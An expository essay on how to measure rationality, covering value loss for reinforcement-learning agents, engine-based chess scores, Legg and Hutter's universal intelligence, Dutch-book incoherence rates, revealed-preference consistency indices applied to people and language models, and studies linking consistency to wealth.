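Reinforcement learning trains a program with rewards. At each step the program observes a state, chooses an action according to a rule called its policy, and receives a reward. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) apply value loss to these programs, looking particularly at what happens when a program trained in one environment is used in another.

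The true value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and then playing as well as possible. The perfectly rational action is the one with the highest true value in the environment where the program works, even if that value is hidden from the program. The rational value loss of any other action is how far its true value falls below that of the perfectly rational action. The expected rational value risk is the sum of the expected losses over all the steps of an episode.

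Suppose ideal play from the start would collect 10. The program's first move reduces the most it can still collect to 7, and its second reduces this to 5. The losses of 3 and 2 add up to the program's total shortfall of 5. So the expected risk is the ordinary regret for one episode, broken down by step. The breakdown depends on valuing each move as if ideal play will follow. If the best plan was to borrow money for a course and finish it, a student who borrows and then drops out has a value loss only for dropping out. A student who knew she would drop out might have done better not to borrow, but this measure would count not borrowing as a loss.

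Usually, no one can observe the expected risk before the program's deployment, so Qian and colleagues define an empirical version, which averages the losses over the training episodes and uses the true values of the training environment. The rational risk gap is the absolute difference between the two. They use it to measure how rational a program is in deployment, given how it behaved in training.

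A small gap isn't the same as a small loss, though. Suppose a program is trained on bets with a 0.8 chance of paying, where accepting is worth +60, and is then given bets with a 0.4 chance, where accepting is worth −20.

| Procedure | Loss in training | Loss in deployment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always decline | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Always declining has three times the gap, even though it is the ideal procedure for the bets the program now faces. A program that lost 60 both in training and later would have a gap of 0. The gap measures how well losses in training predict later losses, so a small gap means small later losses only if the training loss was small too.

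The theory splits the sources of the gap in two. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training and working environments. Qian and colleagues prove that it is at most

*L*<sub>s</sub>*H* × *W*<sub>start</sub> + *H*²*L*<sub>s</sub>(*L*<sub>p</sub> + 1) × *W*<sub>change</sub>.

*H* is the number of steps in an episode. *W*<sub>start</sub> is the distance between the two environments' distributions of starting states, and *W*<sub>change</sub> is the distance between their rules for moving from one state to the next. The constants *L*<sub>s</sub> and *L*<sub>p</sub> cap how sharply values and states respond to such differences. If both constants are 1, *W*<sub>start</sub> is 0.1 and *W*<sub>change</sub> is 0.01, the limit is 1 + 2 = 3 for an episode of 10 steps and 2 + 8 = 10 for one of 20. The second term, which comes from *W*<sub>change</sub>, quadruples when the episode doubles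 in length, so small differences in how states change can matter much more in long tasks.

The intrinsic part comes from the learning algorithm, which trains on a limited number of episodes while its own policy keeps changing. One term in the upper limit on this part shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. Another grows with the variety of value functions the program could represent, because a very flexible program can fit chance patterns in its training episodes. A third depends on the number of available actions and doesn't shrink with more training. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the gap will close, even after unlimited training in an unchanging environment.

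### Taxis and cliffs

Qian and colleagues tested the theory on two small simulated tasks. In Taxi, the program collects a passenger from one of four landmarks on a grid and delivers them to another. In Cliff Walking, it must cross a grid without falling off a cliff, with a penalty of 100 for falling. Taxi has 500 states and Cliff Walking has 48, few enough for the researchers to calculate the true values exactly.

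They trained a neural network for 5,000 episodes, replacing its chosen action with a random one 10 per cent of the time, and then evaluated it without random replacements. Some versions had an L2 penalty, which limits the network's flexibility by discouraging large weights. The table gives averages over five runs. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Strength of L2 penalty | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
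|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 | −42.84 | 206.67 | −96.34 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.07 | −16.16 | 150.13 | −43.24 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.24 | −18.08 | 204.48 | −41.86 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26.95 | −13.54 | 167.81 | −41.74 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.31 | −15.02 | 206.66 | −41.84 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.16 | −22.18 | 162.72 | −41.18 |

The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap in both tasks, cutting it by more than half in Taxi and by about a quarter in Cliff Walking. Training on varied environments also reduced the gap. Replacing more of the program's actions during training, up to 70 per cent, increased it. Qian and colleagues say the results fully agree with their predictions.

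In the table, however, two of the five penalties left the Cliff Walking gap almost unchanged, although the reward improved from −96 to about −42. In Taxi, the best reward came with the largest gap of any penalised version. The unpenalised Taxi gap also varied widely, with a mean of 35.34 and a standard deviation of 22.91 over five runs. The paper calls the correlations between gap and reward strong, but they range from −0.32 to −0.56, and even −0.56 leaves more than two thirds of the variation in reward unexplained.

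A program can perform badly and still have a small gap, as the paper shows with a variant of the Cliff Walking test. The untrained program soon falls off the cliff, which ends the episode, so it has few steps on which to lose value. The gap grows as the program learns to stay on the grid without finding the goal, and shrinks again only once it starts reaching the goal.

Qian and colleagues choose an objective standard, under which an action can fall short even if it was the best choice given the agent's beliefs. They give two practical reasons. Modern training is so opaque and uses so much data that working out what a program could have known may be intractable, and a measure of behaviour bears more directly on how the program affects people. The objective standard is reasonable for predicting how well a program will perform. It is harder to defend as a definition of rationality, because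 a player who sensibly accepts a bet on an unknown device still has a value loss of 20 if the device turns out to be of kind B.

For larger tasks, where no one can calculate the true values, the paper uses the program's own learned estimates instead. If those are never off by more than ε, this adds at most 2*H*ε to the limit on the gap. But a program that always picks the action it rates highest has no loss by its own estimates, however wrong they are. Betty, who gives every coin a 0.9 chance of landing heads, would also get a perfect score if judged by her own estimates.

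### A chess engine as the standard

Nobody knows the true values of chess positions, but programs called engines play far better than people. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) uses an engine's evaluations in place of the ideal. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The expected point loss of a move is the expected score after the engine's preferred move minus the expected score after the player's move. The game point loss is the sum of these losses over a game, so a total of 1 means the player's mistakes add up to the difference between a win and a loss.

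Engines have traditionally evaluated positions in hundredths of a pawn, which is a poor unit for this purpose. Giving away a pawn may lose the game from an equal position but may not affect the result from an overwhelming one. Ismail converts pawns to points using the results of games that the engine Stockfish played against itself.

His game intelligence score starts with the player's result minus their game point loss. A player who wins with mistakes totaling 0.4 points starts with 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while one who draws without a mistake starts with 0.5. He then adjusts for the opponent's rating, except among grandmasters, and rescales the score so that ordinary players average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, as in an IQ test.

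This happens because the result already reflects both players' mistakes. If the engine's evaluation changed only when someone made a mistake, a player's result from an even position would be 0.5, minus their own losses, plus their opponent's. Subtracting their losses again gives

0.5 − 2 × (own losses) + (opponent's losses).

So the score rewards a player for their opponents' errors, which makes it something other than a measure of distance from the ideal.

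In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen had a slightly higher average game point loss than Viswanathan Anand (0.41 against 0.40) but also a higher score (161 against 159). The formula implies that Carlsen averaged about 0.6 points a game and Anand a little under 0.5. In a larger set of elite games, Bobby Fischer, Carlsen and Garry Kasparov all scored 157, even though Fischer lost 0.75 points a game to mistakes and Carlsen only 0.66. Ismail suggests that Carlsen and Fischer provoked more errors from their opponents. That may be right, but weaker opponents also make more errors, and the grandmasters' scores are not adjusted for that.

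It may still be reasonable to credit a player for provoking errors. Ismail points out that top players sometimes choose a move the engine rates lower because it improves their chances against a human. Suppose the engine rates a quiet move at 0.50 and a trap at 0.45, but this opponent will fall for the trap often enough to make it worth 0.60. Choosing the trap loses 0.05 by the engine's ratings, but choosing the quiet move loses 0.10 against this opponent.

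Games between engines show another weakness of the standard. An engine always picks the move it rates highest, so by its own evaluations it never makes a mistake. Ismail therefore has each engine judge its opponent's moves. Stockfish's average game point loss is −0.14, which means its moves tended to leave it better off than its opponents' evaluations had suggested. Real value loss can't be negative, so a negative figure is a sign that the judge is weaker than the player. A player stronger than the judge might get a better score by choosing a worse move that the judge prefers.

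### An average over every computable environment

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess, could do nothing else. A measure that covers only chess would rank it above almost everyone. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter try to avoid this by averaging an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. They are defining intelligence, but what they measure is success in reaching goals, so their score is also a candidate for a general measure of how well a procedure chooses. The score of an agent π is

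Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ),

where *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, which never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In one of their examples, a questioner points to each of twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?". You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, yes is the sensible answer, but unknown to you, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent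 answer, and their weights favour it on average. If describing the exception takes 10 more bits, the environment with the shooting gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the one without it.

By this score, Deep Blue ranks below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, picks the best of them 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. The learner can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment, while Deep Blue excels only in one fairly complicated environment. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights them in the same way and takes the action with the highest expected reward. An agent's shortfall from AIXI is an average value loss over all these environments. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

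The weights are also open to question. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at 100 or below. The weights also depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, or what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. One agent earns 0.5 in X and nothing in Y, while another earns 0.3 in X and 1 in Y. The first agent scores higher only if X has more than five times the weight of Y, so changing the language can change which agent scores higher.

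| Length of the descriptions | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| X takes 3 bits, Y takes 6 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| X takes 6 bits, Y takes 3 | 0.008 | 0.130 |

The ranking has reversed, though neither agent has changed. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the full measure has the same problem in an extreme form. Some choices of weights bring AIXI's score as close to the minimum as you like, and any computable policy, even a program that always answers no to the questioner, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under suitable weights.

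Leike and Hutter's proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, this prior can put a great deal of weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. An AIXI agent with this prior will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards. They conclude that the intelligence score is entirely subjective without some natural choice of reference machine, and no one has found one.

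*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the same sum works for a narrower class of environments. This narrower average may be easier to defend. For example, someone who wants to compare poker players can average over the hands they are likely to be dealt. The weights then reflect how likely each hand is, which other people can check.

### What can change the ranking

Multiplying every utility by ten multiplies every value loss by ten and divides λ by ten, but it doesn't change how the procedures rank. Changing how much outcomes matter relative to one another can reverse the ranking. Suppose the player choosing between procedures A and B has insurance that covers any loss beyond 15. The player now loses 15 instead of 100 in A's occasional disaster, so A loses 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 that B still loses.

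Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, a loss of 10 for one person isn't comparable with a loss of 10 for another. One remedy is to divide each loss by the difference in utility between the best and worst options. Without the insurance, A then scores 0.1 and B scores 0.02. But adding a fourth option worth 10,000 less than the best lowers those scores to 0.001 and 0.0002, which makes both procedures look more rational even if neither ever picks the new option.

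The weights on problems can matter just as much. Accepting a bet on a kind B device, which has a 0.4 chance of paying, loses 20, and declining one on a kind A device, which has a 0.8 chance, loses 60. If a share *q* of the devices are of kind A, always accepting loses 20(1 − *q*) on average and always declining loses 60*q*. The two losses are equal at *q* = 0.25, so always accepting is closer to the ideal than always declining only if more than a quarter of the devices are of kind A.

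The choice of probabilities bears most directly on whether more rational players win more. For example, the player with a kind B device has evidence that supports a 0.6 chance of winning, although the true chance is 0.4.

| Standard | Average loss from accepting | Average loss from declining |
|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight | 60 | 40 |
| Best by the true chances | 20 | 0 |
| Best by the player's evidence | 0 | 20 |

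Both average losses are 40 higher when measured in hindsight than when measured by the true chances, because even someone who knew the chances couldn't foresee how each play would turn out. By either measure, the losses from accepting and declining differ by 20, which is also the difference in their average payoffs. These differences always match when the procedures face the same plays, because each procedure's average loss is the ideal's fixed average payoff minus its own. So if rationality means a small loss by the true chances, more rational players win more on average by definition.

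If rationality means losing little value as judged by the player's evidence, a rational player is no longer guaranteed to win. Accepting loses nothing by that standard, but always declining wins for as long as the player keeps the kind B device and learns nothing.

All these figures also assume that the ideal action is the one with the highest expected utility, but maximin often picks a different one. In games where someone has predicted the player's choice, an action with no loss under causal decision theory may have a large loss under evidential decision theory, or the reverse. The subtraction argument also fails in these games, because the prediction can depend on the player's procedure, so two procedures may never face the same plays.

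## Measuring inconsistency, and whether consistent people do better

Calculating value loss requires probabilities and utilities. A shopkeeper watching a customer has neither. She sees what he buys and at what prices, but not how far any purchase fell short of his ideal. She can still check whether a single set of preferences could have led to all his purchases. If none could, either he made a mistake somewhere or his tastes changed, even if she can't tell which purchase was the mistake.

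A consistency index measures how far a set of choices is from what any single stable preference could produce. Similar measures exist for beliefs, where the standard test expresses inconsistency as an amount of money.

### Beliefs that guarantee a loss

A man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.60 to him, and so is a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry, so he will pay 1.20 for the two. Exactly one of them will pay out, so he loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, he would sell the two tickets for 0.80 and have to pay out 1, again losing 0.20.

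A set of bets like this is a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called credences "incoherent" if they leave the person who holds them open to a Dutch book and "coherent" if they don't. Coherent credences are the ones that obey the laws of probability. But this division has only two classes, so it puts someone with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 in the same class as someone with 0.9 and 0.9.

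The size of the sure loss alone doesn't measure inconsistency, because anyone can make it larger by trading more tickets. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed dividing the sure loss by the amount at risk. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they considered three ways to measure the size of a bet: the most the bettor can lose, the most the other side can lose, and the number of tickets, which they called the neutral measure. When the man buys a rain ticket for 0.60, he can lose at most 0.60 and the seller can lose at most 0.40. For several bets at once, they either added up the sizes or used only the largest, and they showed that these are the two extremes among all the methods that meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

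The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio of sure loss to size that anyone can force by choosing how many of each ticket to trade. With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the worst case is trading equal numbers of each ticket. The neutral rate is then 0.20/2 = 0.1 if size is the total number of tickets, and 0.20/1 = 0.2 if size is the larger of the two numbers. The same calculation gives the other rates below, for this man and for a second man whose credences are 0.9 in rain and 0.35 in no rain.

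| Measure of size | Credences 0.6 and 0.6 | Credences 0.9 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tickets, total | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Number of tickets, larger of the two | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Most the buyer can lose, total | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Most the buyer can lose, larger of the two | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Most the seller can lose, total | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Most the seller can lose, larger of the two | 0.50 | 0.38 |

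The second man pays 1.25 for the pair, so his sure loss is larger, and he is more incoherent on four of the six rates. He is less incoherent on the other two because they divide by the largest single loss, which is bigger for his bets. So which man is more incoherent can depend on the method, even when each has only two credences.

One reason to prefer the neutral rates is that they distinguish small mistakes from large ones. Suppose someone pays 1.01 for a voucher that is certain to be worth 1. He is sure to lose 0.01, which is also the most he can lose, so his rate is 1 if the size of the bet is what he can lose. His rate would still be 1 if he paid 50. The neutral rates are 0.01 and 49. But neutral rates depend on the choice of ticket. If each ticket paid 2 instead of 1, someone could make the same bets with half as many tickets and have the same sure loss, but his neutral rate would double.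 Schervish and colleagues don't find this troubling, since an incoherent person can set mismatched prices for the two kinds of ticket anyway.

They also measure the incoherence of a common habit in statistics. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 1, and a statistician has one noisy measurement of it. She rejects 0 only if a result that high would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time when the true value is 0. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, her rule is best for someone whose credence in 0 was 0.76 before the measurement. If the standard deviation is 2, it is best for someone whose credence was 0.67. But the noisiness of the instrument is no evidence about the quantity, so she is acting on two different credences in the same thing. A gambler who trades with her in both situations can guarantee that she loses at a rate of up to 0.083, measured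 against the total she can lose. This is about half the rate of 0.17 for the man with credences of 0.6 and 0.6.

### Whether it helps to become more coherent

A sure loss shows that something is wrong with a set of credences, but reducing that loss may not make them better. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), De Bona and Staffel ask when less incoherent credences are also more accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It adds up the squared distances between a person's credences and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0.

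The man with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether it rains or not. The nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, score 0.50, and the midpoint, 0.55 and 0.55, scores 0.505. Each step towards coherence lowers his score, which makes him more accurate whether or not it rains. De Bona and Staffel prove that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy in this way, for suitable pairs of measures.

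Whether becoming coherent makes the man more accurate, though, depends on how he changes his credences. If he moved to 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain, he would be perfectly coherent, but his score would be 1.62 if it rained, more than three times as bad as before. De Bona and Staffel therefore claim that being more accurate and being less incoherent can both be better, but not that the two claims are equivalent.

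Staffel goes further in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). She argues that moving towards the nearest coherent credences also reduces exposure to Dutch books, so it makes a person's credences better both at representing the world and at guiding action. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek objects to the claim about guiding action. He considers Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but whose credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Joshua's neutral rate of incoherence is 0.3, and moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce it to zero. Suppose he then has to choose between two options.

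| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 |

The true chances make F worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 and G worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6, so G is the better choice. Joshua picks G if he goes by his credence in heads and it is below 1/3, or if he goes by his credence in tails and it is above 2/3. His credence in heads now leads him to G, and his credence in tails leads him to F. Moving both credences towards 0.5 makes him harder to exploit but makes his decisions worse, because his credence in heads passes 1/3 and starts leading him to F, while his credence in tails never reaches 2/3.

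If Joshua instead keeps his credence in heads and raises his credence in tails to 0.8, he also becomes coherent, and both credences lead him to G. His Brier score would then average 0.32, against 0.50 for credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Konek proposes measuring how well credences guide action by looking at the choices they lead to, using the same family of scoring rules that philosophers use for accuracy. He argues that if the rules for accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some way of becoming coherent is guaranteed to improve both.

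The example relies on Joshua knowing the chance. Konek agrees that if Joshua knew nothing about the coin, moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 would be as good a way to improve as any. But people usually know something about what they're betting on, so there may be better advice than taking the shortest way to coherence.

It is also unclear how someone should stay close to coherence while learning. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) finds that incoherent people who revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, can become more incoherent, depending on what they happen to observe. Two equally incoherent people could therefore end up with different scores through luck alone. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Accuracy and Coherence* adds that people with limited powers often have to accept some risk of incoherence to balance it well against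 accuracy, even when they could reduce that risk. If that is right, an incoherence in someone's beliefs doesn't show that they chose a bad way of forming them.

### Choices that contradict each other

Economists have a comparable test for choices. It assumes almost nothing about what a person values, except that more of something is better than less. Suppose a buyer twice spends his whole budget of 12 on tea and coffee. When tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, he buys 2 packets of tea and 5 of coffee. When tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, he buys 5 of tea and 2 of coffee.

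| | Cost of 2 tea, 5 coffee | Cost of 5 tea, 2 coffee |
|---|---|---|
| First visit (tea 1, coffee 2) | 12 (bought) | 9 |
| Second visit (tea 2, coffee 1) | 9 | 12 (bought) |

On the first visit, he could have had the other bundle and kept 3, so his choice implies that he prefers 2 tea and 5 coffee. His choice on the second visit implies the opposite, so no stable preference can lead to both choices.

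These choices break the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If a person's choices imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that they prefer A to B, GARP forbids them to pick B when A would have cost less. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) cite the economist Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that if a finite set of choices satisfies GARP, the person could have been maximising some utility function.

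GARP is pass or fail, but Afriat also proposed a way to grade the failures. His index, often called the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest fraction to which you can shrink every budget and have no contradictions left. If you shrink the tea buyer's budgets to a fraction *e*, his first purchase implies a preference over the other bundle only if that bundle costs no more than 12*e*. The contradiction disappears when 12*e* falls to 9, so his index is 9/12 = 0.75. Perfectly consistent choices score 1. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls the index the most common measure of this kind, and explains that a score of 0.95 is as if the consumer had thrown away 5 per cent of their budget, which means the tea buyer's score is as if he had thrown away 25 per cent.

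The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. For the tea buyer it is 1/2, since either choice is consistent on its own. The money-pump index is the profit a trader could make from his inconsistent choices, as a share of his spending. A trader could buy 2 tea and 5 coffee when they cost 9 and sell them to him when they cost 12, then do the same with the other bundle. The trader would make 6 on the buyer's total spending of 24, so the index is 0.25. A higher money-pump index means the choices are less consistent.

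The indices can diverge on longer lists of choices. If the buyer makes 23 more purchases that don't conflict with anything, his Afriat index stays at 0.75, because it depends on the worst contradiction, but his Houtman–Maks index rises to 24/25 = 0.96. As with value lost and match rate, the first index reflects how bad the contradictions are and the second how many choices they affect. Varian's index is less strict than Afriat's because it allows each budget to shrink by a different amount, and for the tea buyer, shrinking one of the two is enough. Choi and colleagues report that all the indices they tried led to similar conclusions about their data.

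The Afriat, Varian and money-pump indices all need prices, so they can't be used for choices without them, such as dishes on a set menu. The Houtman–Maks index can, because it only counts how many of the choices fit together. Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2023), in *A rational measure of irrationality*, instead measure how far someone's choices are from the nearest pattern that a preference could explain. Suppose a diner picks fish over pasta, pasta over soup, and soup over fish, but picks fish when offered all three. If she had been willing to take either dish when offered only soup and fish, her choices would fit a preference for fish over pasta and pasta over soup, with fish and soup unranked. This only requires adding fish to one choice, so the distance by the simplest method is 1.

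That method only counts dishes, and Carpentiere and colleagues think it misses too much about which dishes they are. They propose a finer distance that accounts for how the rest of the menu fits with each choice. They also criticise an older index, which counts how many different rankings it takes to explain all of a person's choices. That index puts nearly every possible pattern of choice in the most irrational class, even when there are few options.

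A high score on any of these indices can also be too easy to get. If the tea buyer's income doubled while prices stayed the same, nothing he bought on the two occasions could break GARP, because he couldn't have afforded the larger bundle the first time. A good test therefore needs many budgets that cross one another, so that a person choosing at random would probably contradict themselves.

A low score isn't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning either. Choi and colleagues point out that a person might slip with the mouse, respond to how the problem is presented, or have preferences that change between choices for reasons the experimenter can't see. But people can also be consistent in a complicated problem because they follow a simple rule, which may imply a preference they don't have.

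### Language models as consumers

Researchers have given the same budget tests to language models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews the results, beginning with a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 by Chen and colleagues. The model divided budgets in four kinds of task, which involved risk, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. Its average Afriat index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and each kind of task had only two goods and fairly few budgets. Chen and colleagues showed that their test had enough power for their purposes, but a test with more goods and budgets would be harder to pass.

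*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares four families of models over 100 simulations in each kind of task. GPT and DeepSeek were more consistent than Llama and Qwen. All four followed the instructions almost perfectly, and the only invalid set of answers came from Llama. As a check on the test, the researchers also simulated 100 agents who made 25 choices at random.

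A model's score also depends on the prompt. *Revealed Rationality* reports that a 2025 study by Wen found models satisfied GARP substantially less often when the prompt gave them a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. A score obtained under a neutral prompt may therefore not apply when someone uses the model for a particular job.

A score near 1 is also hard to interpret. A program that always spends half of its budget on each good would score exactly 1 without considering what anyone wants. It would do well for a user who likes that division and badly for one who doesn't drink coffee.

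### Consistency and household wealth

If consistency is a sign of good decision-making in general, consistent people should do better outside the laboratory. Choi and colleagues tested this with 1,182 adults from a panel representative of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online about how to divide points between two accounts. Adding a point to one account usually meant giving up more or less than one point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and one of the two accounts at random, and paid the person €0.25 for every point they had put in that account.

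The average Afriat index in the Dutch sample was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a person's contradictions. In an earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though they made 50 choices and so faced a stricter test. In the Dutch sample, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, and those with less education scored 2.6 points below those with more. Women scored 2.4 points below men, and older people 5.1 points below younger ones.

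The researchers had wealth data for 703 households, along with a score for the person who handled each household's finances. Mean wealth, excluding pensions, was €164,130, and the median was €93,000. The main analysis covers 517 households and controls for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, or about €17,000 for the median household. The figure ranged from 15 to 19 per cent across different versions of the analysis.

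This is a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise. If the two were unrelated, there would be about a 1.7 per cent chance of a result at least this strong. The main analysis uses logarithms, so it leaves out 74 households with negative wealth, which may have made some of the worst financial decisions in the sample. An analysis in euros includes them, and its evidence is a little weaker, with a corresponding chance of 5.4 per cent.

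Education, income or personality might make people both consistent and rich, so Choi and colleagues check how the link between consistency and wealth changes as they adjust for different factors. Adding two earlier years of income barely weakens the link. Leaving out education strengthens it by only about 7 per cent, so measured differences in schooling explain little of it. Adjusting for attitudes to risk, expectations of a long life and conscientiousness also makes almost no difference, although conscientious people did seem to be wealthier.

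Intelligence is harder to rule out. The only usable measure was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Among the 467 people who took both this test and the consistency test, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.193. Each extra correct answer on the puzzles went with about 12 per cent more wealth, and adjusting for puzzle scores somewhat weakened the link between consistency and wealth. But three puzzles measure intelligence only roughly, so adjusting for them removes only part of its influence. The panel had also taken a short Raven's test, a standard test of reasoning with patterns, but their answers varied too little for the researchers to use it.

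Other researchers had measured consistency in a second way, by giving some of the same people a different set of risky choices and estimating how often each person chose at random. The correlation between this estimate (reversed, so that higher means more consistent) and the Afriat index was only 0.178, so a person's rank on one is a poor guide to their rank on the other. Yet in the 326 households with both measures, one standard deviation less randomness was associated with 17 per cent more wealth, and the Afriat index was still separately associated with wealth, though that link was less certain. The two measures may capture different skills that both help people build wealth, or they may be poor measurements of the same skill.

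The researchers also looked for decisions that could connect consistency to wealth. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, and more consistent people kept somewhat less of their wealth in current and savings accounts. Dutch tax law was very generous to homeowners with mortgages, so buying a home was often a good financial decision. If this is how consistent people got richer, they might have gained less in a country that favoured homeowners less.

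None of these adjustments rules out that wealth makes people more consistent, and adjusting for more differences wouldn't either. Someone with savings and a mortgage gets practice at weighing one use of money against another, which could help with dividing points between accounts. Random assignment could separate the explanations. If a lottery gave some people extra schooling, for example, any later difference in consistency between the winners and the losers would have to come from the schooling or its effects, rather than from how bright or rich they were to begin with.

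### When inconsistent people earn more

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, found the opposite relationship between consistency and money. They gave 881 people 40 choices between earlier and later payments and 32 choices involving risk, then calculated how much each person could expect to earn from all 72. Most people were inconsistent about time, and most broke the rules of expected utility theory. Both groups had substantially higher expected earnings than consistent people, even after adjusting for social and economic differences and for how much risk they took.

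The explanation, quoted in *Beware Consistency* on the blog Overcoming Bias, is that most of the consistent people were consistently impatient or averse to risk. Suppose people repeatedly choose between a certain 50 and an even chance of 120 or nothing. Someone who always takes the certain money averages 50, someone who always gambles averages 60, and someone who chooses each option half the time averages 55. If four out of five consistent people always take the certain money, consistent people average 52, which is less than the inconsistent people's 55.

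If winning means getting a higher average payoff, the consistent people in this experiment lost, but they didn't necessarily choose badly. A person who prefers a certain 50 to an even chance of 120, and takes the 50, has zero value loss by her own utilities. The people who switched may have earned more money but ended up further from what they valued. Household wealth has the same weakness as a measure of success, since some people would rather work less or spend more while they are young.

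The result may come from the scoring, because the same choices determine both a person's consistency and their payoff. But Berg and colleagues report that people who were inconsistent in one kind of choice also did better in other kinds, which makes the advantage harder to explain by the scoring.

The two studies are compatible, partly because they test for different things. GARP doesn't require expected utility, so a person who breaks the rules in Berg and colleagues' experiment could still get a perfect score in Choi and colleagues'. They also measure success over very different periods. In a short experiment, someone who takes the riskier or later payment more often will usually earn more, whatever their reasons. Wealth builds up over decades of decisions about jobs, homes and debts. In the Dutch sample, people who took more risks in the experiment had slightly less wealth, but the estimate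 is too uncertain to rely on.

### Consistent and still wrong

A perfectly consistent person can also choose badly by standards that almost everyone accepts. Suppose someone in the Dutch experiment always puts every point into the blue account. Their choices fit a stable preference for blue points, so they get a perfect consistency score of 1. But in some rounds, they could have up to 50 points in blue or up to 100 in red. The computer is equally likely to pay out either account, so putting everything into red gives them the same chance of winning twice as much, and no attitude to risk can justify choosing blue.

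| Strategy | Blue holds up to 50, red up to 100 | Blue holds up to 100, red up to 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything into blue | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| A random point on the line | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Everything into the cheaper account | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If both kinds of round are equally common, the person who always picks blue earns exactly as much on average as someone who chooses at random. Only 29 of the 1,182 people came close to always picking the same account, but many others made milder versions of this mistake.

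Choi and colleagues therefore calculate a stricter score. They add a mirror image of each choice, with blue and red swapped, and compute the index for all 50 choices, because the two accounts are equally likely to pay out and a sensible person should treat them alike. Someone who always picks blue now contradicts themselves badly, since their mirrored choices are all red. The average score falls from 0.881 to 0.733.

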